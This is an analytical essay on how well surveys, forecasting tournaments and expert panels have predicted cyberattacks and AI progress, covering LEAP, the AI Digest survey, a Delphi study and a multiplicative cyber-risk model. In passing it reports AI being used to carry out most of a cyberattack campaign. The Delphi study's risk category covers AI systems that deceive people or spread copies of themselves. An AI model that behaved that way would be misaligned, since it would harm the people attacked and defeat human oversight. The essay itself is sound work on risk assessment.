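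Black Hat also asked attendees whether their own organisation would have to respond to a major breach in the next year. The share who thought so was 72% in 2016, 67% in 2017, 59% in 2018, 65% in 2019 and 70% in 2020. The organisers should be able to check these predictions easily by asking each year's respondents whether they had dealt with a major breach since the last survey. In 2017, Black Hat called earlier respondents' concerns "well-founded", but its evidence was that breaches in general had become more frequent and costly, which doesn't show how many respondents had suffered one.

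At least one prediction seems to have been wrong. Black Hat (2019) reported that over 60% of respondents thought hacking of voting machines would likely affect the next US election. After the 2020 election, federal and state officials said they had found no evidence that anyone had compromised a voting system.

The 2020 survey included a vaguer question about the same election, and 31% answered that cyberattacks and disinformation would leave the results "always" in doubt. Millions of Americans did doubt the results, largely because of false claims about fraud. Those respondents could therefore say they were right, even though the hacking they may have had in mind didn't happen.

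### The World Economic Forum's rankings

Executives and others make similar predictions in the *Global Risks Report*, which the World Economic Forum publishes each January. The 2024 edition ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks* describes the respondents as 1,490 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations.

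AI was less prominent in the survey than in the headlines. IISD lists the top-ranked risk as misinformation and disinformation, but the trade site article *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF’s global risk list as elections loom* attributed it to AI. The Forum also emphasised AI and predicted that the link between false information and social unrest would "take centre stage" in that year's elections, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Disinformation Tops Global Risks 2024 as Environmental Threats Intensify* (2024).

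Early evidence from the 2024 elections was fairly reassuring about AI. OpenAI reported that May, in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), that the propaganda campaigns it had caught had not significantly increased their audiences by using its services. But OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, could see only its own users, and was writing before many of the year's elections.

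Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who criticised the use of extinction probabilities in policy, later examined 78 cases of AI-generated political content from elections in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. This suggests that AI did less damage to the elections than many had feared, although a collection of known cases can't show how many votes the content changed.

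None of this proves the Forum's ranking wrong. Respondents ranked risks by severity over two years, and the misinformation category covered every kind, not only misinformation made with AI. Misinformation could have been the worst problem of the period even if AI produced hardly any of it. The ranking also didn't include probabilities that could be scored against what happened.

The Forum's best-known miss came in January 2020, when its report ranked infectious disease tenth for impact and left it out of the ten most likely risks, just as COVID-19 was starting to spread. Leaving it off the likelihood list wasn't necessarily a mistake, because severe pandemics are rare and one was bound to start in a year when few people expected it. The impact ranking is harder to defend, since the 1918 influenza pandemic had killed tens of millions of people. The next report ranked infectious disease first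 for impact.

### Do surveys lead events or follow the news?

The jump in concern about infectious disease came after the pandemic had begun, too late to serve as a warning. Responses to security surveys also follow events to some extent. In 2017, Cylance's respondents named Russia as the biggest threat to the US. Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that China had been the main enemy a few years earlier, after the US indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking.

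In May 2021, just after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the IT association ISACA polled more than 1,200 of its US members. Security Magazine reports that 84% expected ransomware attacks to become more common in the second half of the year. According to ISACA, 46% considered ransomware the threat most likely to affect their organisation in the next twelve months. But without a poll from the month before, we can't tell how much of this concern was new.

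Black Hat attendees' views on ransomware hardly changed after the WannaCry attack spread around the world in May 2017. In a survey that June, 36% called ransomware the most serious new threat, compared with 37% a year earlier. The share who listed it among their greatest concerns rose only from 15% to 17%. Professionals who already know about a threat may not change their minds much when it makes the news.

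A survey that follows the news can still be accurate, since criminals copy methods that work and last year's attacks often predict next year's. A pollster could test whether the survey adds anything to the news by checking whether practitioners' rankings predict the next year's incidents better than a list of the previous year's most common ones.

### Right direction, wrong date

The predictions about AI attacks were right about the direction of change, as criminals adopted AI and used it more over time. But this was easy to foresee, because criminals adopt most technologies that are useful to them. A poll in 2017 would probably have found that most security professionals expected AI attacks eventually, whether those attacks were one year away or twenty. Such a poll would therefore have been little help in deciding when to prepare.

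The date matters to anyone paying for defences. A company that spent $100,000 a year on special protection against AI attacks from July 2017 would have spent about $800,000 by the time of the extortion campaign against 17 organisations. For slower decisions, such as whether to replace old systems or train new staff, knowing the direction of change can be enough.

Other people underestimated how much AI would help attackers. Microsoft and OpenAI were probably right in February 2024 that AI gave attackers only limited help, but the campaign in which Claude did 80–90% of the work became public just 21 months later. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, made a better prediction in 2023. He told Infosecurity Magazine that ChatGPT wrote worse phishing emails than criminals did and that its malware wasn't good, "at least not yet", but that it would improve at both. He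 gave no date, but readers can learn what to watch for from his reasoning, unlike from BlackBerry's percentages.

The best-timed warning came from the Five Eyes agencies, which can see far more attacks than a typical survey respondent. They said in June 2026 that the change would take months, and the rise began in September. However, the NCSC, which reported the rise, is part of one of those agencies, Britain's GCHQ, so independent incident counts would be a fairer test.

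### Predictions that are still open

Some predictions that practitioners made in 2026 have not yet reached their deadlines. Dark Reading's readers expected agentic AI to be the year's top attack vector, and 97% of Arkose's respondents expected an AI agent to cause a material incident within twelve months.

British officials have added two forecasts that later polls could be compared with. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in early November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. In the same month, NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

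| Prediction | Deadline | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI is the top attack vector of 2026 | 31 December 2026 | An agreed way to rank attack vectors |
| Organisations suffer a material incident caused by an AI agent | February 2027 | A follow-up survey of the same 300 leaders |
| The UK sees an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents | "Coming months" | A fixed period and a minimum increase |
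| AI-powered attacks hit UK critical infrastructure | November 2028 | Definitions of "AI-powered" and "critical infrastructure" |

The NCSC partly solves the problem of vague wording by using phrases that British intelligence assessments tie to ranges of probability. "Highly likely" normally means 80–90%, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) uses it to forecast that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity. If the agency also gave deadlines and measurable thresholds, outsiders could check whether 80–90% of its "highly likely" forecasts over several years came true. "Real prospect" isn't one of the standard phrases, so Horne's warning can't be scored this way even if people agree on what counts as unprecedented.

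## How accurate have AI researchers' forecasts been?

AI researchers' forecasts are often easier to score than those of security professionals, because researchers have given probabilities and dates for fairly well-defined events, such as an AI system winning a mathematics contest. Researchers have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### The 2022 tournament

The 3% and 0.38% estimates of the probability of extinction from AI that Narayanan and Kapoor cited came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known.

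Four of these outcomes measured AI progress. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
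| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters', so these results favour the experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65, but that treats the results as independent. Much the same advances in language models produced all four results, so anyone who underestimated those advances in 2022 would probably have been wrong about all four.

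An earlier test, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

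Participants in the tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

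Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

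Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the median forecast would beat about 84% of individuals. But it didn't beat trend extrapolation, and it couldn't correct an error that most participants shared, such as underestimating language models.

### Accuracy and views on extinction

The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Their short-term accuracy is therefore no reason to favour either high or low estimates of existential risk.

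We therefore can't use the scores to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts could have done better on AI because they understand language models better, and still have no special insight into whether AI will kill everyone.

The result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is unrelated to estimates of extinction risk, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and only some were about AI. If luck accounted for 90% of the variation in scores and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.5, the expected correlation in the data would be 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.16. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 could be due to chance, so the tournament could easily miss a strong relationship.

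More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result would test forecasts of capability rather than of extinction.

### Milestones from the researcher surveys

In the 2016 researcher survey, respondents estimated when 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, would become feasible for AI. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if the laboratory chose to.

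Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the forecasts after about six and a half years. To allow for the year in the definition, he compared the outcomes with what researchers had expected within five and a half years. Their answers implied that about 9 milestones would be feasible, and Levermore judged that 10 were. The researchers seem to have got the overall pace about right, although some of the judgments were subjective and his 90% confidence interval ran from 7 to 15.

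The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who expected nine milestones to be met but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore was more impressed by the forecasts, partly because randomly swapping them between milestones produced a much worse score, 0.31, in the first version of his analysis. But that score is easy to beat, since a 50% forecast for every milestone scores 0.25. His method also rounded many probabilities, so small differences in score mean little.

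AI progressed faster in writing and coding than researchers expected, and more slowly in games and robotics. Researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about the start of 2022. In 2023, researchers still listed this among the tasks they expected AI to be able to do within the next ten years.

The longer forecasts about mathematics predicted far slower progress than has occurred. The table gives the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached 50% probability, using the 2016 figures and those Grace and colleagues report for 2023.

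| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2033 or earlier | Very probably feasible |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals | About 2060 | 2045 | At least partly met |
| Solve a long-standing problem from a list, without further human input | Not asked | 2050 | Met in September 2026 |

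The last milestone closely matches what OpenAI did. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize, and six were still open at the start of September 2026. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set an unreleased model on all six, using up to 10,000 AI agents at once, and that the agents solved one after working for about 88 hours.

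OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, or "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that a computer can check. Researchers in 2023 had expected such a result to take 27 years, but it took less than three.

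There is some dispute about how much the model relied on people's work. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools to work on closely related problems. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's unpublished work, but couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

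It is harder to judge whether the theorem milestone has been met, because it includes choosing what to prove. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results in October. Many may be good enough for a leading journal, but solving problems that people have posed is only part of the milestone.

Checking long-range forecasts early makes researchers look more cautious than they may be. A forecast that something will happen in 2050 can prove too late in any year before then, but it can't prove too early until 2050 has passed. Among forecasts whose dates have passed, some were too late and others were too early, including some in robotics, where progress was slow.

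### LEAP's early record

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, asks about the next few years as well as the distant future to build a track record sooner. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel's 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their reasoning in writing.

For many quantities, panelists give the values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. This separates each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In the first three surveys, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, which is consistent with his view that people can build a meaningful forecasting record on AI milestones but not on extinction.

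In the second survey, conducted in August and September 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* quotes this wording. The superforecaster interviewed there said the question hadn't felt harder than others. The table gives the experts' medians from the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

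| Deadline | Median expert forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

OpenAI's proof arrived less than a year after the survey closed, so all three forecasts can be scored together. The 60% forecast looks respectable only because its deadline was so distant. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts also disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

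A second Millennium problem was solved on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had guided the search himself and credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

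Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The earlier result surprised even OpenAI's staff. The researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

AI overtook some of LEAP's coding forecasts even faster. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the best earlier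 models had each solved one.

LEAP also included a question about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's 80% time horizon is the longest software task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

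After that, the record needed to rise by only about 10% in almost eight months to pass the experts' forecast, and a single doubling would take it above six hours, so the forecast was very probably too low. The superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026 was almost the same, at 3.5 hours, but they expected models to reach eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Superforecasters therefore don't always expect slower progress than experts.

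When AI progresses faster than forecasters predicted, the question resolves sooner, so these early results could exaggerate how much the panel underestimated progress. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. That forecast could still turn out too high, but it can't be checked for several years.

### The AI Digest survey

One group predicted benchmark scores much better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of that year's AI progress from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, analysed the results. The table includes the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the answer. An 80% interval is a range that the respondent thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

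| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
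| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average across the benchmarks, about 80% of respondents' intervals contained the result, so their confidence was about right. They were much too confident about revenue.

The respondents were an opt-in sample, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their answers are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, but an unrepresentative sample can still forecast well.

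The survey's respondents also had an easier task than the tournament's participants. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of up to three, and the survey gave them the latest scores to extrapolate from. Some answered after seeing a major advance, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. The overall median was almost exactly right partly because these errors cancelled out.

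Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030, the median date, predicted the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner. As in the tournament, people with very different long-term views had similar short-term records. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030, but this pattern gives that inference little support.

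### From capabilities to harms

A person can predict benchmark scores well without knowing how AI will affect the world. Benchmarks mostly consist of tidy tasks with clear answers and quick feedback. Epoch AI points out that real AI research involves far messier work, so even a high score on a test of research skills wouldn't prove that AI can automate that research.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' Brier scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The ratings depend on OpenAI's policies as well as on what its models can do.

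Respondents did worst on the weapons question, where many doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error among specialists, who expected a dangerous biological capability to be years away when a model already had it. Such errors matter more than wrong forecasts about benchmarks, because they might lead governments and companies to delay safeguards they already need.

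Still, a capability is only one of the things that a harm requires. For a particular kind of AI-enabled attack, the chance of harm in a given year is roughly:

P(AI can do it) × P(someone tries, if it can) × P(defences fail, if someone tries)

Suppose an AI researcher puts these at 10%, 20% and 5%, which gives a 0.1% chance of harm. If the capability then arrives years early, the first probability becomes 100% and the chance of harm rises to 1%. The researcher's mistake about capabilities made the forecast ten times too low. But a colleague who predicted the capability correctly and wrongly thought defences would fail half the time would forecast a 10% chance, which is ten times too high.

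A good record of forecasting benchmark results is evidence only for researchers' estimates of the first number. Once a capability exists, people who still disagree about the danger mostly disagree about the other two numbers, so researchers lose most of their advantage.

People can also draw very different conclusions about danger from the same capability. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes the possibility seriously, but suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both know the proof arrived sooner than almost anyone expected, but that doesn't settle which of them is right about the risk.

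Faster progress also doesn't show that researchers' 5% estimate of extinction risk is too low. The original question had no deadline, so a researcher who expected very advanced AI in 2060 and now expects it in 2035 could reasonably give the same answer. But the estimate should rise if the researcher had been counting on those 25 years to make AI safe. To find out whether the timing matters to researchers' estimates, a pollster would have to ask them how likely extinction is if such AI arrives by 2035, and how likely it is if such AI arrives in 2060.

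## Do structured panels get better evidence out of experts?

Most surveys record each respondent's first answer, without reasons, and count everyone equally. Expert elicitation is a more formal way of getting probabilities or quantities from experts. Organisers may show experts each other's reasoning, split a hard question into easier ones, or give more weight to people who do well on test questions. Two recent studies of AI risk used the first two methods.

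### Three rounds with 272 experts

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ran from September to November 2025. It covered 24 risks, and experts rated only the ones they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert might put 40 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe", 10 on "catastrophic" and the other 20 on the two lowest levels.

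Between rounds, the organisers showed experts charts of the group's answers and AI-generated summaries of the anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But it also makes the experts' answers less independent, so an expert who moves towards the group may have learned something or may just be conforming. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study that used a different method, describes Delphi studies as "forcing agreement". The AI study didn't force agreement, and its experts still disagreed sharply at the end about how likely catastrophic harm was.

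On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, which covers AI systems that can deceive people, help develop weapons or spread copies of themselves. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%.

These figures assume "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. When the experts instead assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. Companies and governments will probably add some safeguards by 2030, so the experts' unconditional forecasts would presumably lie between the two sets of figures.

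The study didn't ask how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the catastrophes only happened together, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

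The results are also means, which a worried minority can raise. If 80% of experts gave a 5% chance and the other 20% gave 90%, the mean would be 22%, although most experts thought catastrophe unlikely. The count of 18 is uncertain too. It includes false information, which has a mean of 12.8% but a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

### What counted as a catastrophe?

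A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as damage to democracy or a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy".

These harms are not equally bad. The study's scale describes a $100 billion loss as "economic collapse", but that is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output of more than $100 trillion. The organisers first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. A type of fraud that cost $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion by 2030, and experts could disagree about whether that was a catastrophe, depending on whether they added up the years or pictured a single disaster. Raising the threshold also left a gap. "Severe" losses stop at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no level to choose.

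Earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi study's estimate of 21.5% is at least 60 times higher. But the tournaments used a stricter definition of catastrophe, the death of about 800 million people, or a tenth of humanity. The same person could reasonably think that far less likely than a $100 billion loss, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from who was asked. Asking one group of experts about both thresholds would help separate the two effects.

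The organisers say their results are broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, since 20% and 2% would count as consistent. The forecast they cite used yet another threshold, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

The researchers defend choosing specialists by arguing that general forecasters don't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that specialists may be less well calibrated, that worried people may have been more likely to volunteer, and that experts may be especially concerned about their own field. They describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, and the 10% line as a convenient way to compare risks.

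This is a fair defence of the study as a ranking, because a bias that raises every figure by a similar amount leaves the order unchanged. However, the organisers also write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and probably require action. That argument only works if the real probability is roughly 10%, and they don't claim that it is.

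Even the ranking is better supported in some places than in others. The top three risks tied for average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. All 272 experts, whatever their specialism, were also asked to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first for concern and power centralisation second, and both were among the top five for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

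### From opinions to a risk model

An expert who answers "21%" doesn't reveal which part of the problem the number depends on. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked about the parts separately. Murray works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. Each of the team's nine models covers one kind of cyberattack and has the same basic form:

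annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The team then divided each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The attacker must complete every step, so the attack's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given success in the step before.

In an invented example, 100 criminals each make 20 attempts a year. They have a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 40% chance of then reaching the important files, and a 25% chance of locking them before anyone notices, so each attempt has a 5% chance of success (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). If each success does $200,000 of damage, the annual harm is $20 million. If AI raises the number of criminals to 120, the attempts to 30, the chance of the last step to 40% and the damage to $250,000, the annual harm rises to $72 million, even though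 no single change is dramatic.

Murray and colleagues first used past incidents and other data to estimate the risk without AI. For one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies, they then asked experts how AI would change the numbers. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

Experts had to suppose that an AI system could solve a particular task from a hacking benchmark, then estimate each part of the model for attackers who had that system. With ten parts and five tasks, each expert had 50 estimates to make. Each included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, then answered again on their own.

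The team combined the answers by simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part of the model from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get an annual harm. Many runs produce a distribution of possible harms. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more of them to succeed. Mixing experts' answers within a run would make high and low values partly cancel out, and the result would look more certain than it should.

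The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues caution that this may be only because probabilities can't exceed 100%. An expert who thinks AI will make a step easier can at most double a 50% chance, but could multiply the number of attackers by 100. So the closer agreement doesn't prove that experts know more about the probabilities.

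The detailed answers also exposed some apparent mistakes. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure without it, and the expert seems to have overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same estimate whether the AI system could solve easy tasks or hard ones. An ordinary survey would probably have counted both answers without anyone noticing a problem.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models multiply factors together, so overestimating each of the four main ones by 50% would make the estimated annual harm about five times too high. The models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards.

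Still, someone who disagrees with the result can find which number led to it. An insurer with claims data could replace the experts' damage estimate and rerun the simulation. The conditional questions also divide the work sensibly. AI researchers can forecast which benchmark tasks AI will solve, and security experts can estimate what criminals could do with a system that solves them. Jackson and colleagues propose the same type of model, a Bayesian network, to help decide when an AI system's cyber risk becomes unacceptable.

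### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

SaferAI's simulation gave all nine experts an equal chance of selection, and the Delphi study took simple averages. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or will learn them during the study, but the experts don't.

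*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes a project on foodborne disease for the World Health Organization (WHO). For one calibration question, experts estimated the rate of confirmed *Campylobacter* infections, a common kind of food poisoning, in the European Union in 2012. The organisers of a study on AI-enabled attacks could ask experts what share of breaches in Verizon's next annual report will involve phishing.

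For each question, an expert usually gives three values: the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 8%, 15% and 30% to the phishing question thinks there is a 5% chance that the true share is below 8%, an even chance that it is below 15%, and a 95% chance that it is below 30%. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the four bins, in that order.

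Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. Let *N* be the number of questions, *p*ₖ the expected share of answers in bin *k*, and *s*ₖ the share that actually falls there. The mismatch is:

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

An empty bin contributes zero. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as *D*. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so higher scores are better.

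The table compares two invented experts who each answer ten questions.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above the 95% value | *D* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration, on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Asha | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| Bruno | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |

For Asha, *D* is 20 × (0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)), or 10.6. Half of the true answers fell outside Asha's ranges, when only about one in ten should have. A well-calibrated expert would rarely miss that many by chance. One answer in ten fell outside Bruno's ranges, almost exactly as expected.

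Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so the model also scores precision. For each question, the organisers set an overall range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, with a margin on each side. If *r*ₖ is the share of that range that bin *k* covers, the expert's precision on the question is:

*I* = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

If the overall range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 has a precision of 1.15, while one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

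An expert's weight is proportional to *C* times their average *I* across all the questions. If Asha averages 1.15 and Bruno 0.23, the products are about 0.016 and 0.155, so Bruno gets 91% of the weight despite being much less precise. The organisers can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. They choose the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score. With a minimum of 0.05, Asha would get no weight.

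### Does the weighting work?

Aspinall and colleagues report that, in an analysis of 33 earlier panels with 321 experts in total, weighting experts by performance scored better than weighting them equally 97% of the time. In the WHO project, where experts took part remotely and had never used the method before, performance weighting scored better in only 69% of 112 panels. Many people sat on several of the WHO panels, so the 112 results are not independent.

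The experts' answers needed correction. Only four of the 72 experts in the WHO project had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29% in the earlier panels. Those who gave more precise answers tended to be less well calibrated, so trusting the most confident experts would have made the results worse. Averaging everyone's answers equally fixed most of the calibration problem but produced vague forecasts. Weighting experts by performance instead more than doubled the average precision, from 0.52 to 1.14, and reduced accuracy only slightly.

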